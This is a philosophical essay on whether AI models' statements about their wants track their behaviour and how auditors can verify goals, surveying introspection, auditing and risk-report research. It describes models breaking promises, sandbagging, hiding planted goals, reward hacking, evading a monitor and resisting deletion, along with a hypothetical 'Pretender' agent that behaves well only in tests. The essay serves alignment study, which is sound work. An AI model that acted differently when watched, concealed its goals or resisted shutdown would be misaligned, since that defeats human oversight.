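Someone who means what she says but rarely acts on it is a harder case. Khani describes Annalisa Coliva's proposal, which distinguishes commitments from dispositions. A person can have a commitment and fail to live up to it, so her avowal of it can be correct even when she is disposed to act otherwise. By this standard, a chatbot could be committed to honesty and still flatter almost everyone. Its avowal would be true but of little use for predicting its behavior. McGeer ties commitments more closely to conduct by requiring a speaker to be disposed to correct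 her lapses. But she describes the necessary level of competence as a vague threshold, so for borderline speakers it will be indeterminate whether the avowal succeeds.

An avowal may also create a want without revealing an earlier one. Nishi Shah and David Velleman raised this problem for Evans's method. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone who answers a question about her beliefs by thinking about world affairs may form a new belief instead of discovering one she already had. Likewise, we can't tell from Nadia's answer why she went running with Tom all last year, and there may still be no fact about which of the two she wanted then.

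This limits how useful an avowal is to an auditor, even if it meets every condition. Asking a chatbot why it praised a story last week may affect how it treats the next story without showing what led to the praise. Most users never ask a chatbot what it wants, so a want that exists only because someone asked would be missing from most of its conversations. Developers could put the same statement at the start of every conversation, but it would then be an instruction from them rather than an avowal by the chatbot.

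## What models' statements about themselves track and change

Researchers can test whether a model's statements about itself track its dispositions by changing those dispositions and checking whether the statements change to match. They can also change what the model says about itself and check whether its conduct changes to match, which would show that making the statement helped make it true. Agreement between a model's words and conduct isn't enough to show either effect, because training may have produced both the words and the conduct.

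### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked whether a model knows things about itself that another model can't learn by studying its behaviour. The researchers gave a model a prompt and asked for some property of the answer it would give, such as its second letter or whether it would favour getting richer. At first the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained them further on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. On new datasets, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted it correctly 36.6% of the time.

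They also trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from another model to change its behaviour, without giving it any examples of predictions about its new behaviour. Where its answers changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the model works out part of the answer it would give and then reads off the property, which is closer to Evans's method than to an inner sense. Their hypothesis would explain why the models couldn't predict the tone of a film review they would write, since they can't compute a whole review before giving a one-word answer. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?", a tendency that an auditor would care about much more than the second letter of its answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama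 76.5% of the time.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict its own outputs more easily because of how it learns, without introspecting. Reversing the roles rules out a difference in ability but not this explanation. The paper compared models' judgements about sentences, such as whether they are grammatical, with the probabilities the models assign to those sentences. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgements tracked its own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

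### Reporting trained preferences

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of behaviour, such as risky choices, and then asked the models to describe themselves. The models described their new tendencies fairly accurately, although the training examples never named those tendencies. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, extended this to detailed preferences. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose on behalf of 100 characters. For example, Macbeth was buying a flat, with random weights assigned to ceiling height and four other attributes. The models saw 50 of each character's choices but never the weights.

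The researchers estimated the weights each model had learned from its choices between new options. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute. The reported and learned weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Before fine-tuning, the same models' reports correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights they later learned, so common sense about flats doesn't explain the result. Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. For GPT-4o, it also raised the correlation for preferences the researchers had not trained, from 0.46 to 0.71.

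The finding by Plunkett and colleagues is the best evidence that a model can report something like a want. But the wants belonged to Macbeth and 99 other characters, and a model that can describe them all may still have no definite want of its own. Plunkett and colleagues also grant that fine-tuning may have taught the models to choose in a certain way and, as a side effect, to describe themselves as choosing that way. The descriptions would then be accurate without depending on whatever produces the choices.

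### Injected concepts

One can test for that dependence by changing a model's internal state directly. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded a model's activity on text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a control text. He then added the difference to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 said that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting. It said so before writing anything from which it could have inferred this. Even at the best setting, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded only about 20% of the time.

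In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's answer where it made no sense. When asked about it, Claude said the word was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activity from before that word, Claude said it had meant to write the word. This second answer shows that Claude's statements about its intentions can depend on its earlier internal state as well as on the text, but the answer was false, because Lindsey had inserted the word both times.

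To count as introspecting, Lindsey requires a model to represent that it is in a state, not just say a word because of that state, but he has only indirect evidence that Claude does this. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that every computation in a language model uses its internal states, so an answer that depends on them needn't involve a separate ability to introspect. If *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) is right, a model might notice that something unusual is happening inside it without knowing what. That would be of little use to an auditor who needs to know what the model wants.

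### Newer models and broader tendencies

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can describe their general tendencies. Their tests covered nine kinds of behaviour, such as giving up a correct answer under pressure, and their 12 entries included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. They correlated each model's measured behaviour with several predictions of it:

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
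|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself, with only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general", with the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, asked about themselves, with the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's answers matched its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they matched other models' behaviour. Asking about "you" instead of asking the general question mainly made the answers more flattering, lowering predicted rates of harmful behaviour by 0.15 on average. The newest models were no better at reporting on themselves, though the data don't rule out a small improvement.

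Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, as Binder and colleagues had, and the models got better at predicting their behaviour on similar questions. But the training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described what they used to do. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can report a single answer because the computation that produces the answer contains it, whereas no single computation contains the rate at which the model gives in to pressure over hundreds of conversations. Wants seem more like such rates than like single answers, at least if wanting something is a disposition to act in many situations. Binder and colleagues' result could therefore be correct even if models can't report their wants.

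*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The correlation between how guarded the models said they were and how guarded human raters found them was −0.14, and the ratings were reliable enough to reveal a strong relationship if one existed.

### When words and conduct disagree

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report, from *revealed preferences*, which their choices show. Models' stated preferences can be very orderly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven recent models to choose between described outcomes, and rankings fitted to some of these choices predicted 94.4% of the others. But offering models the outcomes they prefer can fail to motivate them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models'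 answers to predict what they would do in the last round of several games, when they had no later rounds to plan for. The most consistent mismatch between their answers and their behavior concerned their own payoffs.

Models can also make the same avowal and act differently. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models expressed strong commitment to their rules in every run, scoring at least 4 out of 5. Under pressure, GLM broke the rules in 6.2% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and Gemma in 2.9%. The avowals did not predict which runs these would be. *Lumen-bench* (2026) tested models that can use software tools. In 8.57% of cases with a substantive tool call, the model took a harmful action while refusing or objecting in words. For Llama 4 Scout, the figure was about half.

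Promises are the nearest thing in these experiments to the commitments McGeer describes. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine leading models announce a move in simple games and then choose one privately. The models departed from their announcements in about 56.6% of scenarios. Most of the models wrote nothing to show they knew they were breaking a promise, whereas Nadia could repair her missed Saturday because she recognised it as a lapse.

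*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested how models handle promises in group chats. With no explicit policy on cancelling promises, three models dropped uncancelled promises in 64%, 36% and 31% of runs. Two others did so in only 8%, but they often kept a promise after someone entitled to release them had done so. When the person a model had made a promise to cancelled it and another participant said to go ahead anyway, the models usually went ahead, even though a third party can't reinstate a cancelled promise. Most of the models seemed to follow whoever had spoken last rather than keep a commitment.

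Models also describe themselves as better at admitting mistakes than they are. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models said in 96.4% of their answers that they typically admit errors explicitly. When they corrected themselves during everyday tasks, they explicitly admitted the error 22.9% of the time.

### Does a statement change what follows?

These comparisons don't show whether the models would have behaved differently if they had said nothing. An experiment in *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) comes closer to testing this. GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay, and then rated him. Its ratings moved towards the position it had argued for, even though it had been told to ignore the essay and give its true attitude. They moved further when it had been told it could choose which side to take.

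Whether a model takes earlier words to be its own affects how they influence it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that, on factual questions, models tended to stick to their first answer when they could see it, but the effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the same answer to another model. So the effect is not simply the influence of any text a model has just read.

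Whether a position is really a model's own may matter less than whether it is labelled that way. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that calling a moral position "your" position could shift a model's later judgements towards it, even if the model had initially rejected it. The effect was strong in older models and much weaker in newer ones. A model that adopts any position labelled as its own is not holding itself to a decision, because a person who held herself to her decisions would object if someone claimed she had made a promise she hadn't.

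These experiments measured opinions and factual answers. None of them compared a model's behavior with and without an avowed want, and no published study appears to have done so. A simple test would be to have a chatbot review the same weak story in three conversations: one where it has said "I want to be honest with you", one where it has said nothing about its aims, and one where the same words appear as a quotation from another chatbot. If the reviews were blunter in the first conversation than in both of the others, that would show that avowing the want had an effect beyond that of reading the words. If they were equally blunt in the first and third, and blunter than in the second, the words would have worked as a prompt, whether or not the chatbot had avowed them.

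Studies of models' written reasoning give some grounds for running this experiment. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimated how likely a model was to take its eventual action at each point in its reasoning. In only 37% of cases, the choice was settled before the model first mentioned an action as a possible decision, so the writing may have influenced the choice in the others. But written reasoning doesn't necessarily bring models' actions closer to their stated values. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that the average distance between the two was 0.1685 without explicit reasoning and 0.1785 with it. The difference is small, but someone who thinks that models make up their minds by deliberating, as Moran thinks people do, would expect reasoning to reduce the distance.

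### Training models to describe themselves

Training on self-descriptions has clearer effects. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its running process or its goal, and about when that thing would cease to exist. The statements expressed no preferences or values. Models trained to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete them. The increase was 52 points for the running process but only 8 for the goal. Across all the measures, 72 of 75 comparisons went in the predicted direction.

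Models that identified with their weights also distinguished between replacements. They approved of being shut down and replaced 74% of the time if the replacement had the same weights, but only 18% of the time if it was an unrelated model. The training text contained no instruction to do this. But human writing includes many characters who resist their own end, and a model told "you end when these weights are gone" may have inferred what such a character would say. The choices were also hypothetical, so the experiment shows that one kind of statement affects another, but does not yet show that either affects what the models do.

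In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on about 340 short reactions to events such as a late bus, all written from one belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable". On other kinds of question, the models became 14 to 24 percentage points more likely to choose replies that fitted the belief. In further tests of three models, the versions trained on "incapable" reactions were 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely as the "capable" versions to answer "I don't know" to questions that both could answer correctly. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not produce the shift.

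The effect was strongest when a model learned the reactions as its own replies. In one model, the shift was 22.0 points for its own replies, 16.5 when the same sentences were the reported thoughts of someone called Sam, and 13.8 when they were first-person entries in a thought record, so the word "I" did not account for the difference. Putting the belief in the prompt, without any training, reproduced the effects on behaviour in 14 of 16 comparisons. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found that initial training on what other people write about AI can have similar effects, without any self-description. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems cut misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and some of the effect survived later training.

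In each of these studies, someone other than the model chose the words and changed the model's weights or prompt. That is more like raising a child to think of herself as honest than like the child deciding to be honest. Developers may also train both how a chatbot behaves and how it describes itself. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes a method that trains a model first to follow a written description of a character and then on introspective text generated for that training. If the resulting chatbot says it wants to be honest and is honest, it may have learned the statement and the behavior separately.

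### Which conditions models have met

An avowal that reports an existing want has to depend on that want. One that helps to create a want has to guide what the model does next, and the model has to hold itself to it. The experiments bear on these conditions very unevenly:

| Condition | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The statement depends on the state it describes | Shown for injected concepts and some simple predictions, but unreliable |
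| Earlier words affect later answers because the model treats them as its own | Shown for opinions and factual answers, untested for wants |
| Avowing a want changes conduct | Untested, although training on self-descriptions changes it |
| The model keeps its commitments and recognises its lapses | Failed often, with large differences between models |
| The avowal changes when the reasons for it change | Untested |
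| The avowal binds the model in later conversations | Untested |

The failures needn't be permanent. The models that dropped 8% of their promises and the one that dropped 64% are all language models, so the difference probably comes from how developers built and trained them. Whether a model keeps a promise also depends on its setup. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that promise to do something later but have no way to do it, for example because they will no longer be running. A chatbot without memory that tells a user "I'll always be honest with you" is making this kind of promise.

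## What verification can mean when several ascriptions fit

Verifying a system's goal ordinarily means finding out what the goal is and then checking that it is acceptable, which works only if the system has exactly one goal. A weaker definition avoids this assumption. Let S be the set of goal ascriptions that fit all the evidence and constraints the auditor accepts. A claim about the system is verified if it holds under every member of S, refuted if it fails under every member, and open if it holds under some and fails under others.

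Philosophers use the same idea, called *supervaluation*, for vague language. *Intransitivity and Vagueness* credits it to van Fraassen in 1968 and Fine in 1975. Suppose Ben is 178 cm tall. "Ben is tall" is true on some reasonable ways of making "tall" precise and false on others, so it is neither true nor false outright. *From Knowledge to Conjectures* (2025) gives a formal version. It starts with an assignment V that makes some basic sentences true or false and leaves others undecided. A *completion* W decides the rest without changing anything V had settled. Then

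φ is supertrue if and only if W(φ) = true for every completion W of V

If Ben is borderline tall, "Ben is tall or he isn't" is supertrue, meaning true wherever we draw the line for "tall", although neither half is supertrue by itself. Similarly, an auditor could verify that the corridor agent wants either the coin or the end of the corridor without verifying which.

An auditor can use this definition without knowing whether a tie is underdetermination or indeterminacy. If one member of S is uniquely correct, a claim that holds under every member holds under that one. If none is, the claim still holds on every acceptable interpretation. But S has to be complete, because an auditor who overlooks an ascription can "verify" something false. It also needs at least one member, since every claim holds trivially under an empty set.

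### Four ascriptions for the corridor agent

Suppose we have only seen the agent walk right to a coin in cell 10, and our constraints leave four ascriptions. The table shows which way each predicts the agent will walk if it starts in cell 6.

| Ascription | Coin in cell 10 | Coin in cell 1, in a test | Coin in cell 1, in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker: it wants the coin and sees where it is | Right | Left | Left |
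| Runner: it wants to reach the end | Right | Right | Right |
| Mistaken seeker: it wants the coin but always believes it is in the last cell | Right | Right | Right |
| Pretender: it wants to reach the end but fetches the coin when it thinks someone is testing it | Right | Left | Right |

We have verified the claim "It will walk right when the coin is in cell 10" because it holds under all four ascriptions. "It will turn back for the coin in a test" holds under only two, but we can find out whether it is true by running the test once.

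If the agent walks right in that run, Runner and Mistaken seeker are the ascriptions that still fit. We have then verified that it will leave the coin behind in deployment too. We have not verified whether it wants the coin, and no test of its behaviour will settle that.

If the agent turns back, Seeker and Pretender both still fit its behaviour, and we don't know what it will do in deployment. Repeating the test won't help as long as the agent can recognise it as a test.

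Even the claim about cell 10 depends on our constraints. If S included every goal that switches at midnight, as the coinend does, we could verify nothing about the future. We can exclude such goals as needlessly complicated, but then what we have verified depends partly on the language we used to measure simplicity.

### Harmless and dangerous ties

Runner and Mistaken seeker illustrate *harmless multiplicity*, in which the members of S predict the same behaviour in all circumstances. Seeker and Pretender illustrate *dangerous multiplicity*, in which the members predict the same behaviour in the tests but different behaviour in deployment. In the dangerous case, the agent would either fetch the coin in deployment or leave it, so everyone should accept that there is a fact to find, whatever they think about wanting.

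How long a dangerous tie lasts depends on how well the system can distinguish tests from real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, study this with a *realism win rate*, which measures how hard it is to tell transcripts of automated audits from real interactions. When they gave the AI running the audits real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, the average win rate in audits for reward hacking (earning reward in ways the developers did not intend) rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of hacking didn't change significantly, which is mild evidence that the models had not been behaving better because the earlier audits were less realistic. But newer models may be more aware of being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs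 of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

Harmless ties can still matter when someone wants to change the system. Suppose an engineer retrains the corridor agent until it fetches coins wherever they are. If Mistaken seeker is correct, she has corrected a false belief and helped the agent get what it already wanted. If Runner is correct, she has replaced its desire with one she chose. People who think we should be reluctant to overwrite a creature's desires would judge the two cases differently.

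The retraining might also provide new evidence, because "all behaviour in all circumstances" covers only what the agent does with its present weights, which training changes. One might expect a single false belief to take fewer examples to change than a desire would. But this expectation is weak, because neither ascription is a claim about how the network stores anything.

If we owe the agent something, we can sometimes provide it without choosing between the two ascriptions. Leaving the coin in the last cell gives the agent what it wants under both. The choice matters in practice only when we can't satisfy both, for example because we can either give the agent the coin in cell 1 or let it reach cell 10. Then we need some way to weigh the two ascriptions, and we can't get one from the agent's behaviour.

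### Four ways to respond

The most cautious auditor claims only what every member of S supports. She never has to withdraw a claim because of a dispute about the nature of wanting, and a claim such as "it will not open the door to the server room" may be all an engineer needs. But if S contains an ascription like Pretender, she can say very little about deployment. She may also be unable to say whether the agent is trustworthy, which is the question people care about most. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* suggests that this depends on whether the agent has the beliefs and desires of a trustworthy system, so "Seeker or Pretender" isn't enough to decide whether to trust it.

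Another auditor might give each member of S a weight, publish the weights and defend them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly argues that formal measures of goal-directedness answer the worry that goals are a matter of interpretation, because they make the interpretation explicit and relative to named candidate objectives. Anyone who deploys a system after testing it must already think some ascriptions more likely than others, and stating the weights lets critics challenge them. But tests can't correct the weights where it matters most. If the auditor starts with odds of 999 to 1 for Seeker against Pretender, tests on which the two agree leave those odds unchanged. Her report of a 0.1% risk then only restates her starting assumption, although a reader might think the tests had established it.

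One can also treat talk of goals as a summary of predictions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adopt Dennett's predictive test for mental states. They accept that several attributions may lead to the same predictions, with perhaps no "ground truth" about which is correct. In their example, someone arrives at work without her keycard and says she left it at home. There may be no fact about whether she believes it is on the bed, in the cupboard or in a coat pocket.

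On this view, harmless ties don't matter, which suits engineers. But the keycard is an easy case, because "it is at home" is true under every more precise version. Runner and Mistaken seeker share no such claim about what the agent wants, and a summary of predictions doesn't settle what we owe the agent. The view doesn't help with dangerous ties either, since Seeker and Pretender lead to different predictions and we don't know which to use.

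A realist will say that there is still a hidden fact to find. This is most persuasive for dangerous ties, since whatever will make the agent turn back or walk on in deployment is presumably already in its weights. Developers have begun to look for such facts with *natural language autoencoders*. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the method, in which one model turns a network's activations into a written description and another tries to reconstruct the activations from it. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, this method revealed cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although the prompt didn't mention grading and the model's output didn't acknowledge it.

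That kind of evidence could separate Seeker from Pretender. However, training rewards the two models for accurate reconstruction, and two descriptions that disagree about what the network wants might allow equally accurate reconstructions. The realist also has no obvious point at which to stop testing. If every internal test fails to distinguish Runner from Mistaken seeker, she can say that the decisive test is still to come, and an interpretationist will say that there was nothing to find. He and colleagues at least identify searches that can't succeed, since no number of trials can certify a claim at zero information distance.

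When a tie between ascriptions is dangerous, the realist's advice to keep searching is hard to reject. An auditor who has to decide before the search ends will also need to state how much weight each ascription gets. Claiming only what all the ascriptions that fit have in common works best for harmless ties, as long as nobody needs to know what the system is owed.

### Auditing models with planted goals

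Researchers can check whether auditing works by training a goal into a model and asking people who don't know the goal to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues did this with a model they had trained to exploit its reward and to conceal that objective. Three of four teams found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools did worse on the same model. It found the objective 13% of the time, partly because it fixated on early hypotheses. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

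Because one model is a small sample, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56. They trained each copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional model called PRISM-4 that had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned from example conversations, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents describing how PRISM-4 had behaved in evaluations. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using two methods of differing strength.

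The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by 2026 standards. It investigated each target model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised the rate to 58.0%. It had a helper model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that examined the target's internal activity were less effective, and one that pushed this activity towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because the targets began reporting faults they didn't have.

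How the researchers had planted the behaviour mattered as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Nobody knows which group a naturally misaligned model would resemble, so developers can't use these rates to estimate how likely an audit is to succeed on a real model. This narrow training may also leave unusually clear traces in a network, so even the lowest rate could be too optimistic.

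In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) come closest to planting a Pretender. *Sandbagging* means concealing one's abilities in a test. One team prepared five models. Two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were benign but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five correctly. They had flagged all three benign models as sandbaggers and missed one real sandbagger, which imitated a weaker model too well for them to catch it by reading its answers. When the rules allowed them to train the models, they got two right. Training on a single correct answer always restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the benign models too. A developer who only wants to bring out hidden abilities could therefore use this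 method without learning which models had been sandbagging.

### Is the planted goal the model's goal?

In these experiments an auditor succeeds by naming the behaviour the researchers planted, so the results depend on whether the model acquired that behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues checked this by running each model through 50 scenarios and having another model score how strongly it showed the behaviour. All 56 models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. Before being trained not to confess, the models also often admitted to their behaviours, which the researchers take as further evidence. These admissions are weaker evidence for the models trained on documents, which could have been repeating the documents' descriptions of PRISM-4.

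These checks establish a behaviour, and usually more than one goal fits it. One of the 14 descriptions is that the model "secretly wants user to become attached". A model trained on conversations that show this might want users to become attached, or it might want to write what PRISM-4 would write. The second possibility is serious because the researchers trained the models to play PRISM-4 and told them in the prompt that they were PRISM-4. One could test it by removing that prompt to see whether the model still tries to make users attached.

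Looking inside the model has the same limitation. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted three objectives in each of two models, including promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse and defending Ptolemy's astronomy. Comparing transcripts that showed an objective with control transcripts revealed internal features that clearly matched the objective. Suppressing these features reduced expression of the objectives from 1.000 to 0.000, while the controls stayed at zero throughout. This is strong evidence about what causes the model to mention the mousse, but it doesn't show whether the model wants people to buy the mousse or has only acquired a habit of mentioning it.

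Smith and colleagues argue that planting a belief or motive in a model can't solve this problem, because checking whether the model has acquired it is about as hard as finding out what an ordinary model believes or wants. They discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically. It might have been planning to get past the monitor, or it might have picked up a reflex to describe some nationalities harshly. To find out, researchers would have to vary what the model believes about the monitor and see whether its summaries change. Smith and colleagues think that password-locked models are probably also following a simple cue and not trying to mislead anyone.

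The researchers therefore know what they trained for and what the model does, but not which of the goals that fit is the model's own. This is enough for most audits, since an auditor who discovers that a model favours Russia has found the problem whatever the model's reasons. But the reasons matter if they affect how the model behaves in other situations. A model that is playing PRISM-4 might stop favouring Russia when someone gives it another name, whereas a model loyal to Russia would continue.

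### How developers word their conclusions

Developers have claimed that their models lack certain goals, that the models behave well in tests and that the risk is low. In its *2025 pilot risk report*, Anthropic is "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 does not have "consistent, coherent dangerous goals". Two of the company's reports on later models, the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 and the February 2026 *Risk Report*, both have a heading that begins "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals".

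A negative claim of this kind is easier to verify than a positive one. We could verify that the corridor agent doesn't want to fall into lava even if we hadn't settled whether it wants the coin or the end of the corridor. But S must not contain any ascription on which the model hides a dangerous goal.

Claims about behaviour in tests describe propensities and don't depend on any view about what a model wants. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which *Claude Fable 5* reproduces, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in tests of its behaviour and slightly behind Mythos Preview. OpenAI similarly says, in passages that thezvi quotes, that its GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Such claims don't break any of the dangerous ties, because a Pretender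 would earn the same scores as a Seeker.

The most prominent conclusions in Anthropic's recent documents are about risk. The summary of the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, says that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low" and refers readers to the August *Risk Report* (2026) on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. The main headings in that report mention capabilities, misalignment and harm, such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low" and "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", whereas the February headings had mentioned goals. "Pervasive" here means that the misalignment shows up across a wide range of inputs.

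A claim about risk can be true under every ascription in S even if the ascriptions assign the model different goals, so a developer can make such a claim even if it can't say what its model wants. The developer can support the claim by showing that its safeguards would prevent serious harm whatever the model wants, or by arguing that the dangerous ascriptions are unlikely.

According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post that goes through the August argument, Anthropic relies mainly on the second. Its central premise is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. If that is right, a model with bad intentions would probably have given itself away, so the fact that nobody has caught one is evidence that there isn't one. Anthropic adds that it saw no severe pervasive misalignment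 in earlier models trained in similar ways. It also found misalignment easy to detect in models it had deliberately trained to be misaligned, although the post reports that the company became less confident about this argument after the attack on Hugging Face. The claim that safeguards would work even on a pervasively misaligned model depends least on what the model wants, but it is also the weakest part of the case. Anthropic is much less sure of it, and says only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

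Calling a dangerous ascription "very unlikely" is a judgement about how much weight it deserves. This is weaker than verification in the sense defined above, and it belongs with the approach of stating and defending a prior. Anthropic does give reasons for its weights, as that approach requires. But a reader who sees only the word "low" in a system card can't tell how much of the confidence comes from tests, how much from safeguards and how much from assumptions about which models training is likely to produce. A developer could make this clear by listing the ascriptions it has considered and saying whether each was excluded by evidence, excluded by assumption or made safe by other means.

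Outside reviewers have only partly filled the gap. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify. One reason is that the AI evaluators come largely from the same family as the model they judge, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. If those assumptions are wrong, the evaluators could all exclude the same correct ascription. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. Reviewers with this access can check whether the conclusions follow from the reported evidence, but they can't run a new test that might distinguish a Seeker from a Pretender.
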